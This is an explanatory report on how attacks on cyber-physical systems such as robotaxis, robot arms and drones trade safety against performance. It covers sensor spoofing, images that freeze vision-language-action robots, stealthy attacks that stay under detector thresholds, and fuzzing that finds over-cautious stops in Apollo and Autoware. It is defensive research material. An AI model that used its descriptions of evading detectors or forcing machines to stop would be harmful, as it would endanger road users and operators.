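# Trade-offs between safety and performance when cyber-physical systems are attacked

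## What an attack on a physical machine can do to its behaviour

A cyber-physical system is a machine or network in which software senses a physical process and acts on it. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones, power grids and chemical plants are all examples. Engineers judge these systems on safety and performance. *Safety* means freedom from physical harm to people, equipment and surroundings. *Performance* is how well and how fast the system does its job, such as by completing trips, moving goods or delivering power. An attacker can damage safety by making the machine do something dangerous, or performance by making it slow down, stop or block the road unnecessarily. Defences that protect safety often make performance easier to attack. For example, if a car brakes at every suspicious reading, an attacker will struggle to drive it into a wall but can easily make it stop.

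Security researchers have mostly studied attacks on integrity, which change a system's output. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point to a second target, *availability*, which is whether the system delivers its service when people need it. Availability matters more as driverless cars spread. In *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, Hong (2026) reported that by August 2026 Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo was running in 11 major US cities and Tesla's robotaxis had reached at least seven.

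### The control loop

A car driven by software follows another down a single lane at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The software repeats the same cycle many times a second. It takes measurements from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which times the reflections of its own laser pulses. Estimation software uses these measurements to estimate where the car and everything around it are. A planner predicts how other road users will move and picks a path and a speed. Controllers turn that plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. The car moves, so the next measurements come from a slightly different place.

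Bulusu (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that puts a subject in order), writes the loop as three equations. With one letter changed, they are:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

The true state of the car and its neighbours at step *k* is $x_k$. The command is $u_k$, and $w_k$ represents disturbances such as wind or a slippery road. The sensors provide measurements $y_k$, which include noise $v_k$. The goal is $r_k$, for example "hold 15 m/s and stay one second behind the car in front". The control rule $\pi$ uses $\hat{x}_k$, an estimate of $x_k$ that the software computes from past measurements and commands. Most attacks work by making this estimate differ from the true state.

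Errors in such a loop feed back into it. Bulusu gives the example of a drone. A single tone at the resonant frequency of its gyroscope produces a false rotation reading, the controller corrects for a rotation that is not happening, and the drone loses its balance. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that perception software rarely passes its uncertainty to the planner. The planner receives a position for the car ahead but no indication of how reliable it is, so the machine often continues at full speed when it should slow down and take another reading.

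### Where an attacker gets in

The most direct way to attack a physical machine is through its sensors. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and the defences against them. Carefully timed laser pulses can add a ghost vehicle to a lidar scan or mask a real one. Forged satellite signals can shift a car's computed position. Some attacks need hardly any equipment. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns against stereo cameras, which judge distance by matching the images from two lenses. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were.

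An attacker can also forge the messages that travel between parts, without tampering with the sensors. Many cars pass commands over a shared wiring system, the CAN bus, and an intruder on that bus can send their own steering or braking commands. In a power grid, an attacker can send forged measurements to a control centre that accepts them as real, which is called false data injection. A network attacker can also replay, delay or drop genuine messages, and a braking command that arrives even a second late may no longer be the right one.

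An attacker can also target a machine's learned model. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes images that make a robot running such a model unresponsive to any instruction that follows. Other attacks delay a neural network's answer without making it wrong, for instance by flooding an object detector with candidate objects to sort through. Gu and colleagues note that a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss these delays.

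Finally, an attacker can place a real object where it triggers the planner's rules and makes the car brake or detour, even though every sensor is working properly. An attacker can also set the goal $r_k$, since anyone with a ride-hailing app can tell a robotaxi where to go.

More capable machines can be attacked in more ways. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a face-recognition door lock, which an attacker can fool only through what it senses, with a robot that plans, handles objects, keeps a memory and uses software tools. Each added ability brings its own weaknesses, and an error in an inner layer can spread to the outer ones.

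An error introduced by an attacker changes how the car moves only if it survives the rest of the loop, and Zhang and colleagues show that it often does not. Suppose an attacker uses laser pulses to create a ghost car. The ghost must be very close to force hard braking directly, and close ghosts are difficult to make because a near object should return a dense, detailed cloud of points. It is more practical for the attacker to sustain a moving ghost at middle distance over many frames, so that the tracking software registers it as a vehicle and the prediction module extends its path into the victim's lane. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

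Each of those steps can fail. Cars combine several sensors, so a camera may still detect what the lidar has lost. Yet only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or positioning were tested against such sensor fusion. Published success rates for single components are therefore weak evidence of how often a whole car would misbehave.

When an error does get through, its type largely determines what the car does. The pairs below are based on the chains that Zhang and colleagues traced.

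| Error inside the car's software | Usual physical result |
|---|---|
| An object that is not there, close ahead | Braking |
| A real object missing | Collision |
| Wrong distance to a real object | Braking or collision |
| Wrong position of the car itself | Drifting or leaving the road |
| Objects detected too late | Collision, in some traffic situations |
| Misread sign or traffic light | Breaking a traffic rule |

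The first two rows account for much of the trade-off. Software that treats every doubtful object as real will rarely miss a pedestrian, but it will brake for nearly every false detection. Requiring strong evidence before braking prevents those false stops, but the software will then sometimes fail to brake for a real pedestrian.

### Five outcomes

The most obvious outcome is an *unsafe action*, one that can itself hurt someone. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical objects defeated some lidar set-ups, causing the detector to miss an obstacle as close as 5 m. A car at 15 m/s covers 5 m in a third of a second.

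*Hesitation* means that the machine responds later than the situation allows. In a trial on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar stream by one second, and a detector that combines lidar with cameras missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. Some published attacks have produced delays of more than eight seconds. The consequences depend partly on design choices, which according to Gu and colleagues include how much slack the system has and what its fallback policy does with a late result. A car that carries on with stale data may crash, while one that stops whenever perception falls behind can be brought to a halt by the same attack.

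Such a stop is an example of *over-caution*, which means slowing, stopping or giving up a task when no real hazard calls for it. In the stereo-camera experiments, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Activists in San Francisco used only a traffic cone. A video that Fortune (2023) reported on told viewers to place one gently on the hood of an empty robotaxi, which then stayed where it was.

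In a *conflict between agents*, machines get in each other's way while each follows its own rules. Waymo cars in one San Francisco neighbourhood honked at each other for hours at night over two and a half weeks, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*. Nobody had attacked the cars, but an attacker could aim for a similar result. Bulusu points out that parts of a distributed system can make incompatible decisions when their clocks disagree, and an attacker can delay messages.

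*Gridlock* is a state in which several agents each wait for another and none can move. In September 2022 attackers sent drivers of Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, fake orders for one address in Moscow. *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (Holroyd, 2022) reports that the jam held drivers for at least 40 minutes and by one account lasted more than two hours. A similar incident involved driverless taxis in July 2025 (Bedigan, 2025), when the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at San Francisco's longest dead-end street and had them all order a Waymo at once. According to Hong, the company disabled rides until the next morning. Every car was going where a customer had asked it to go, with no failed sensor or forged message.

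One of the five outcomes can lead to another. A car that stops needlessly causes gridlock if the cars behind cannot pass, and a collision if the car behind is too close. Ma and colleagues make the general point that individually safe decisions can add up to unsafe behaviour.

### How an attack differs from a fault

San Francisco also had a robotaxi jam that no attacker caused. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of battery in the traffic after the fireworks and stopped in the road. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes hours of gridlock. To a driver stuck behind the cars, this jam would have looked much like Walz's, but an attacker chooses when, where and how often a jam happens.

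Invented numbers can illustrate how an attack differs from random faults. Suppose that random sensor faults make each car brake needlessly once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that a tunnel takes one minute to drive through. If 2,700 cars use the tunnel each hour, they spend a combined 45 hours in it, so a false stop happens there about once every 222 hours, or roughly nine days. An operator could tolerate that. But an attacker with a device at the tunnel mouth might cause a false stop every few minutes, and would choose rush hour. The random fault rate would be no use to engineers planning for such an attack.

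Timing also matters on a finer scale. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016) defines an attack partly by when it starts and how long it lasts, because a physical system keeps changing and is more vulnerable in some states than in others. One attack that Zhang and colleagues review forges satellite signals only when satellite data can override the car's more reliable sensors. Random interference would seldom occur at those moments.

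An attacker can also break the assumption that backups rely on, which is that components fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a million times. Researchers have built objects that fool both sensors at once, and the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to such objects.

Attacks are hard to tell from faults because attackers can shape a disturbance to resemble ordinary noise. According to *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023), an attack can mimic a fault or set off several in a coordinated series, and a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. For example, restarting a healthy sensor does not stop an attacker who is manipulating its readings from outside.

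### Safety and performance as separate measures

The two cars in the lane are enough to put numbers on the trade-off. Let every car be 5 m long and keep a time gap of *h* seconds to the car in front. At 15 m/s each car then takes up 15*h* + 5 metres of lane. In an hour, 3,600 × 15 = 54,000 metres of traffic pass a fixed point, so the hourly flow is

$$\text{flow} = \frac{3600 \times 15}{15h + 5}$$

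An attack can reduce a road's capacity without causing a collision. If it lowers the cars' confidence in their sensors, so that they increase the gap between them from 1.0 s to 2.5 s, capacity falls by more than half, from 2,700 cars an hour to about 1,270.

Safety has to be calculated separately. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and can brake equally hard, a follower that takes half a second to react loses 7.5 m of the gap before it starts braking. A 1.0 s gap is 15 m, so 7.5 m remains.

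Suppose, for simplicity, that the car relies only on its distance measurement and that an attacker adds a constant error to it. If the car in front appears 12 m too close, the follower drops back until the reading is 15 m again. The true gap is then 27 m, and if every car does the same, flow falls to about 1,690 cars an hour. If the car in front appears 10 m too far away, the follower closes up to a true gap of 5 m, which is less than the 7.5 m it needs, so it will hit the car in front the next time that car brakes hard. Until then the flow formula gives 5,400 cars an hour, twice the normal figure, so the attack would look like an improvement if flow were the only measure.

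By the same arithmetic, cars would need a measured gap of 27.5 m to stay safe under the largest error in the stereo-camera study, which overestimated the distance by 20 m. That gap allows 20 m for the error and 7.5 m for the reaction. It would cut flow by more than a thousand cars an hour, to about 1,660, even if no attack ever happened. A real car could do better by checking the distance with radar or lidar, but much of the dispute among researchers is over how much this would help.

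### Three views of the trade-off

One view is that a machine should stop whenever it is unclear whether it can continue safely, because a lost trip is easier to make up for than an injury. Another view is that if a machine always stops in such cases, attackers can stop it whenever they want, which is itself a successful attack. A third view is that the conflict between safety and performance comes mostly from poor design, and that better sensing and fallback behaviour can keep a machine both safe and moving.

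Much of the disagreement is about facts. The first view assumes that a stopped vehicle is safe, which is doubtful in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. It fits power grids and pipelines even less well, because shutting them down can itself cause harm. The second view depends partly on how far a false alarm spreads through a fleet, because a stop that delays one car by a minute is only a nuisance unless other cars copy it, which can close a district. The third view requires machines that can distinguish a false alarm from a real hazard in a fraction of a second. The disagreement is also about measurement, since experiments alone cannot settle how many lost hours of service weigh as much as one crash.

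## The case for stopping when in doubt

On the first of the three views, safety is a constraint that a machine must satisfy at every moment, and performance is whatever the machine can achieve within that limit. The machine rules out every action that might hurt someone and then picks the most useful action that remains. The designer does not decide how many minutes of delay to accept in exchange for a lower risk of injury.

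The main argument for this view is that people can recover from a delay but not from a death. A robotaxi that stops for a shadow delays its passenger by a minute, and the operator can refund the fare and correct the software. After a fatal crash, the company may not recover either. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests and in December 2020 sold its self-driving business, which was also losing a great deal of money.

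Another argument applies only when there is an attacker. An engineer who expects nothing worse than random faults can weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on. If a needless stop does harm *C*, a crash does harm *H* and the hazard is real with probability *p*, stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*. If a crash is as bad as 100,000 needless stops, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 1 in 100,000. But engineers estimate *p* from past driving, and an attacker can choose situations in which the software wrongly gives a high probability that the road is clear. A constraint depends only on a limit to what the attacker can do, such as how far they can shift a distance reading, so it doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

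### A known safe state

For decades, safety engineers have identified a safe state for each machine and added a function that brings the machine there when something goes wrong. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. IEC 61511-1, a related standard for process plants, defines the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in a Schneider Electric glossary. The definition does not mention stopping, so engineers have to work out what the safe state is for each machine.

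An industrial robot arm is usually safest at a standstill. The first part of ISO 10218, the standard for these robots, covers emergency stops, protective stops and cybersecurity, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*. It also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows as a person approaches and stops if they come too close. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) extends the requirements to the whole work cell around the robot. Stopping suits a factory because a motionless arm rarely hurts anyone and a worker can restart it, whereas a car that stops on a motorway can endanger the traffic behind it.

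### How a safety filter works

A safety filter applies the same principle continuously. It is a component that checks each intended action and changes any that would take the machine out of the set of safe states. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula that measures how far the machine is from danger. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a widely used version in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

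The designer first chooses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when the machine is in danger, so the safe states are those with $h(x) \ge 0$. The filter must keep $h$ from falling below zero. One way would be to forbid $h$ from ever decreasing, but then a robot could not take a single step towards a wall, even from the far side of a room. Ames and colleagues used a looser condition, shown here in its simplest form:

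$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $h$ may fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as the machine nears the boundary and is zero there.

In every control cycle the planner proposes an action $u_{\text{des}}$, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

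The solution $u^*$ is the permitted action nearest to the one the planner proposed. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

Consider a robot that is 3 m from a wall and must stay at least 1 m away. If its distance from the wall is $d$, then $h = d - 1$. When the robot drives towards the wall at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate, so $\dot{h} = -v$ and the condition becomes

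$$v \le \alpha (d - 1)$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the robot may move at 2 m/s. If the planner asks for 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, but a request for 1.5 m/s goes through unchanged. A robot that always drives at the limit is 1.74 m from the wall after one second and 1.10 m after three. It keeps getting closer to the 1 m line without crossing it. (This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real filter must also allow for braking distance.)

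Now suppose that an attacker may have shifted the distance reading by up to 1.5 m. A reading of 3 m could mean a true distance of only 1.5 m, so the filter has to subtract the largest possible error:

$$v \le \alpha (d_{\text{measured}} - 1.5 - 1)$$

The limit at 3 m drops from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a more general form of the same step, subtracting a bound on the estimation error from $h$.

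| Distance reading | Speed limit if the reading is exact | Speed limit if it may be wrong by 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0 (the robot stops, or backs away if it can) |

The margin also reduces the floor space the robot can use. In a 10 m by 10 m room, a robot that must stay 1 m from the walls can use 64 square metres. With the extra 1.5 m, it can use only 25.

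Ames and colleagues also showed how to combine a safety limit with a performance goal, using adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind other cars. The hard constraint was that the car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front, a common rule of thumb. The desired speed of 22 m/s was a soft constraint, which the software relaxed whenever the two conflicted. In their simulation, a car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s. It sped up to 22 m/s while there was room and then slowed to match the car ahead.

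### Attacks that cause collisions

Two simulation studies of ordinary cruise-control and braking software found that attacks can cause crashes as well as inconvenience, which makes this strictness easier to justify.

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) stud
ies a hostile driver in the driving simulator CARLA. Four cars drove in a line on a straight highway, with no room to change lanes. The attacker drove the front car, and the three behind it used adaptive cruise control to hold a fixed gap. The attacker could only accelerate and brake, and tried to make the cars behind collide with each other while staying out of the crash. Every sensor worked properly and nobody forged a message. A search program ran the simulation repeatedly, adjusting the attacker's driving to find manoeuvres that achieved both goals.

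With simple braking patterns at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the searches found 778 successful attacks. The colliding cars differed in speed by 6 to 9 km/h on average, and by 25 km/h at worst. When the attacker could vary the throttle and brake freely, at speeds of up to 30 m/s, the searches found another 4,672. These counts show that the weakness was easy to find, but they do not measure how often a hostile driver would succeed on a real road, because the program searched for failures and learned from each attempt. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that an attacker could repeat a working manoeuvre against other cars with the same software, whereas human drivers react less predictably.

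They suggest widening the gap between cars. Most of the crashes happened at gaps of 5 to 9 m, and the attacker had the least success at 11 m or more, particularly at the lowest speed. With cars 5 m long travelling at 20 m/s, widening the gap from 7 m to 11 m cuts the flow from 6,000 cars an hour to 4,500. The 1.8-second rule would require 36 m and allow only about 1,760 cars an hour. A defender of the first view would reply that the extra capacity was never safe to use, since a gap of 7 m at that speed puts the following car only about a third of a second behind. The short gaps also limit what the study shows about cars on the road today, which usually leave much more space.

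Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied attacks that use physical objects to confuse a car's lidar. They tested two controllers: adaptive cruise control, and automatic emergency braking that acts when a collision is less than 1.2 seconds away. They inserted the errors that such attacks are known to cause into the list of objects the controllers received, rather than recreating the attacks themselves. In 720 runs without these errors, the cars braked hard only for real hazards.

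The most dangerous error was briefly failing to detect the car ahead. When the car went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The opposite error, detecting an obstacle that wasn't there, triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs.

The effects of distance errors also depended on their direction. When obstacles appeared 20% too far away, cars in the highway runs braked later and had smaller safety margins. When obstacles appeared too close, cars in stop-and-go traffic made 46% more emergency stops and drove 8% slower on average. A designer who has to accept one of these errors has good reason to prefer underestimating distance, although sudden braking raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

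Ganiuly and colleagues then tried a fallback that slowed the car whenever its perception became unstable. The share of highway runs in which the car collided after it stopped detecting another vehicle fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, and average travel time rose by 6.8%. This is some of the most direct evidence for caution under attack, since it measures both the benefit and the delay. But the collision rates apply only to attacks that have already deceived the car's perception, and many real attempts would fail before that point.

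### When the filter relies on false readings

A filter that receives corrupted measurements calculates safe actions from the wrong hazard locations. Suppose the robot near the wall has no margin for error, and an attacker makes the wall look 1.5 m farther away than it is. The robot slows down as the filter requires, but when it reaches the wall, the sensor still reads 1.5 m. The filter therefore still permits 0.5 m/s, and the robot hits the wall at that speed without ever leaving the safe set as the filter calculates it.

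A margin solves this problem only if the designer knows how large the error can be. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that one established type of robust barrier function guarantees safety only under a known bound on the uncertainty. For sensors under attack, that bound may be too large to be useful. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered recorded video to make the camera model in OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, misjudge the distance to the car ahead. Random noise hardly affected the model, but the strongest attack produced an average error of 34 m when the car ahead was within 20 m. A filter that allowed for this error would hold the car back even on a nearly empty road.

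Defences applied to the image helped only partly. When Chen and colleagues randomly resized and padded the images, the average error at close range fell from 34 m to 5 m. But at distances of 60 to 80 m, the same treatment changed an error of about 8 m to one of 21 m in the opposite direction.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to avoid large margins by detecting the attack. The paper's detector compares each measurement with the value the software expected and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. An attacker who forges measurements that keep the difference just under the threshold can gradually drag the estimate away from the truth.

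In an example from Stafström and colleagues, the estimation error could never exceed 1.22 units in normal operation, but could reach 19.37, almost 16 times as much, under an undetected attack. The attacker pushed the simulated system into the unsafe region without setting off an alarm when the filter allowed for an error of 1.22, but the system stayed safe when the filter allowed for 19.37. They warn that such a large margin may reduce performance.

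The designer could lower the alarm threshold instead, which limits what an attacker can do undetected but causes more false alarms. Stafström and colleagues proved that if the threshold is high enough to avoid every false alarm, their error bound under attack can never be smaller than the bound in normal operation. In their example, even a threshold of almost zero would leave a bound of about 5 units, because the attacker has cut the software off from its real measurements and it can't correct ordinary disturbances.

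A third option is to redesign the estimator to give measurements less weight. This limits the attacker's influence but usually increases the error when there is no attack. If a system is unstable without outside control, as many drones are, an undetected attacker can make the error grow without limit, so no fixed margin is enough.

These results weaken the claim that a constraint needs only a limit on what the attacker can do, because sometimes no usable limit exists. Defenders of filters can fairly reply that removing the filter would not help, because the robot would still rely on the same false readings and would have no safety check at all. They would keep the filter and give it better information, for example from several kinds of sensor. That is a good reason to use filters, but it also means that a filter's mathematical guarantee is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

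### What filters cost robots

Filters can also make robots worse at their jobs. Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms run by vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a strict filter may block useful actions near the edge of the safe set, and that a slow one may delay the robot enough to cause the collision it was supposed to prevent.

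In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter called AEGIS and tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes. A robot arm had to complete everyday tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an unrelated object near its target or in its path. The arm avoided collisions in 17% of episodes without the filter and 69% with it.

The filter also raised the average rate of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked its target. On long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The model may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task.

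*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this approach. AEGIS protects only the end of the arm, while Agarwal's filter also covers the wrist and forearm and tracks moving hazards. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. The share of episodes completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

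In a test with stationary hazards, the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish its task in 1.5% of episodes without the filter and 21.9% with a version of it. The arm did not fail more often overall, although this increase looks like the over-caution that critics predict. The share of episodes in which it both hit the hazard and failed its task fell from 38.5% to 16.4%. The filter had mostly replaced failures that involved a collision with failures that did not, which is the exchange that supporters of stopping when in doubt recommend.

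Agarwal also tested the filter on a small physical arm, running 16 episodes with it and 16 without. The arm touched the hazard in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without it, and completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. These are too few episodes to measure the loss in performance precisely, but the differences are in the same direction as in the simulations. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Agarwal included an attacker, so their results show how much a filter reduces performance in normal use but not how well it would work under attack.

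Even with the filter, more than a quarter of the simulated episodes ended in a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of their remaining collisions to perception errors, such as misidentifying the obstacle or underestimating its size. Agarwal's software chose the wrong object to avoid in 6 of 624 episodes in one condition. When the filter could find no safe action, the arm carried out the model's original command instead of stopping. Agarwal proposes safe fallback behaviour as a future improvement.

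How much performance the robot loses also depends on what the filter does when it intervenes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares two methods. On one task, the robot succeeded in 52% of trials when the filter chose the safe action closest to the planned one, and in 33% when the filter substituted an action of its own. With the second method, the robot followed the required order of steps slightly more often (86% against 80%).

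The filter's own calculation adds little delay. AEGIS took 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. Agarwal's larger filter took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of steps, while one call to the robot's model took about 177 milliseconds. Working out what to avoid is much slower. In Agarwal's system, naming the hazard and finding it in the camera images took about 1.6 seconds at the start of each episode.

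Many designers therefore use two loops. In the design Li and colleagues describe, a fast loop checks distances and forces about 100 times a second, while a slower one uses a large model to interpret the scene about once a second. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 cm between the fast checks and 2 m between the slow ones. The fast loop can stop the robot before it hits a known obstacle, but the robot cannot recognise a new kind of danger until the slow loop has interpreted the scene.

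Some designers limit the loss of performance by using the filter less. *ProbeAct* (2026) warns that adding a permanent safety zone after every minor error restricts a robot too much and lowers its success rate. After a first failure, its software pushes the arm back and lets it try again, and adds a permanent zone only if that does not work. It also switches the filter off while the arm grips and carries an object, because a strict ban on contact would interfere with both tasks. The robot keeps more of its performance, but the filter does not protect it during those phases.

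## The case that forced caution is a successful attack

If a machine is designed to stop when it is uncertain, an attacker can stop it by making it uncertain. According to the second of the three views, this is a successful attack even if nobody gets hurt. Security engineers already consider it an attack when a flood of fake requests takes a company's web server offline, even though the attacker steals nothing. Supporters of the second view want to apply the same standard when an attacker causes a robotaxi to stop.

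A stopping rule also makes it easier for an attacker to succeed. Suppose that a car has ten safety checks, any of which can order a stop, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of making each one miss a real hazard, or a 5% chance of making it raise a false alarm. Suppose also that the checks fail independently. To cause a crash, the attacker must get a real hazard past all ten checks, which has about a one in ten trillion chance of working. To force a stop, they only need one false alarm, and the chance of getting at least one is about 40%. Each extra check makes a crash less likely and a forced stop more likely. Real checks are not independent, so the figures would differ, but more checks would still give the attacker more ways to stop the car.

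### Defining an over-cautious decision

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) named this kind of attack on driving software *semantic denial of service*. The term covers any attack that turns a normal driving decision into an over-cautious one, so that the car fails to complete its trip or performs much worse. The car may stop, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires. The software runs as written, without crashing or hanging, but reaches a bad driving decision.

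The attacker in their study may only add ordinary objects that follow the rules of the road, such as boxes by the roadside, parked bicycles or a car driving in its lane. They cannot tamper with the victim's software or sensors. Dumping an obstacle in front of the car does not count as an attack, because stopping is then the right decision.

The difficult part was deciding when a stop is over-cautious. A test program can easily recognise a collision, but no official document lists the situations in which a car ought to keep going. Wan and colleagues wrote their own rules, which they call *planning invariants*. Each one names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects around the car, and states what the car should still do. For a car following its lane, the rule is

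$$\big(\text{every } x \in O \text{ is irrelevant}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car does not stop}$$

where $O$ is the set of objects around the car. A stationary object is irrelevant if it lies completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A vehicle is irrelevant if it is following the car or shows no sign of entering those lanes. The same goes for a pedestrian who stands or walks off the road without heading into the car's path. If every object passes and the car stops anyway, the decision was over-cautious.

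Their program, PlanFuzz, searches for such decisions. It starts from 40 recorded simulator drives covering eight driving situations and adds objects at random, moving any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position. It then runs the planner, measures how close the planner's calculations came to the line of code that orders a stop, and repeats the process with variations of the most promising arrangements. The planner receives every object's exact position, so perception errors cannot explain the results. In repeat runs, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

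### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested two versions of the planner in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and one planner from Autoware, another open-source system. All three were flawed. The seven flaws in Apollo also existed in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

| Planner | What the car is trying to do | What sets off the flaw | Result |
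|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Follow its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Change lanes | A car following behind | Misses its turn, may never arrive |
| Apollo | Pass a parked truck using the oncoming lane | A vehicle or object in front of the truck | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Pass a parked truck using the oncoming lane | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Cross at traffic lights | A person standing nearby | Permanent stop |
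| Apollo | Cross at traffic lights | A person leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Cross at a stop sign | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Follow its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Follow its lane | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Only one of the nine looks like a programming mistake, a faulty range check that makes Apollo refuse to pass the truck because of an object off the road. The other eight come from distances and rules that the designers deliberately made cautious. Relaxing these could reduce safety, whereas the range check can be corrected without giving anything up.

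Wan and colleagues took three of the flaws and ran each more than ten times in a simulator with the complete driving system. In one, a car running Autoware drove down a single-lane road with a cardboard box on each side. Autoware keeps 1.2 m between the car and any object. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the boxes stand at its edges, the width that the planner considers usable is

$$3.5 - 2 \times 1.2 = 1.1 \text{ m}$$

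A typical test car is 2.11 m wide with its mirrors, so the planner finds no way through. The lane is empty, and a car in the middle of it would clear each box by about 0.7 m. The simulated car stopped 10 m short of the boxes and was still there half an hour later. After reading the code, Wan and colleagues concluded that the car would never have moved again.

The researchers repeated part of this test with real equipment. In a parking lot, they marked out a 3.5 m lane, put a cardboard box and a trash can beside it, and drove a Lincoln sedan along it by hand while recording lidar data. Autoware's output for every frame of the recording was a decision to stop. The flaw therefore also occurs with real sensor data, although for safety reasons the software never controlled the car.

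Another case involved Apollo at a four-way stop, where vehicles leave in the order they arrived. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that got there first and waits for them to go. It counts anything within 5 m of the centre of a lane as waiting in that lane, even though a highway lane is typically only 3.6 m wide. Bicycles parked at the roadside joined the list and never left it, so the car waited indefinitely at an empty junction.

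The last case stopped Apollo from changing lanes. Apollo treats a lane as occupied if a nearby vehicle comes within 2.5 m of the lane's centre line. If lanes are 3.55 m wide, a 2.11 m wide car driving in the middle of its lane has its side 3.55 − 1.055 = 2.495 m from the centre of the next lane, just inside the limit. A car following close behind the victim can therefore make Apollo treat the next lane as occupied without entering it. The victim misses its turn and has to find a new route, where the follower can block its lane change again.

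### What a smaller buffer would risk

The obvious remedy for the boxes is a smaller buffer. A car of width $c$ can pass between objects at both edges of a lane of width $w$ only if the buffer $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{w - c}{2}$$

The buffer can be at most 0.695 m in the 3.5 m lane. Apollo's 0.4 m buffer is within that limit but too large for the narrowest urban lanes, which are 2.7 m wide. It would leave only 1.9 m for the car in those lanes, so it would have to shrink to 0.295 m.

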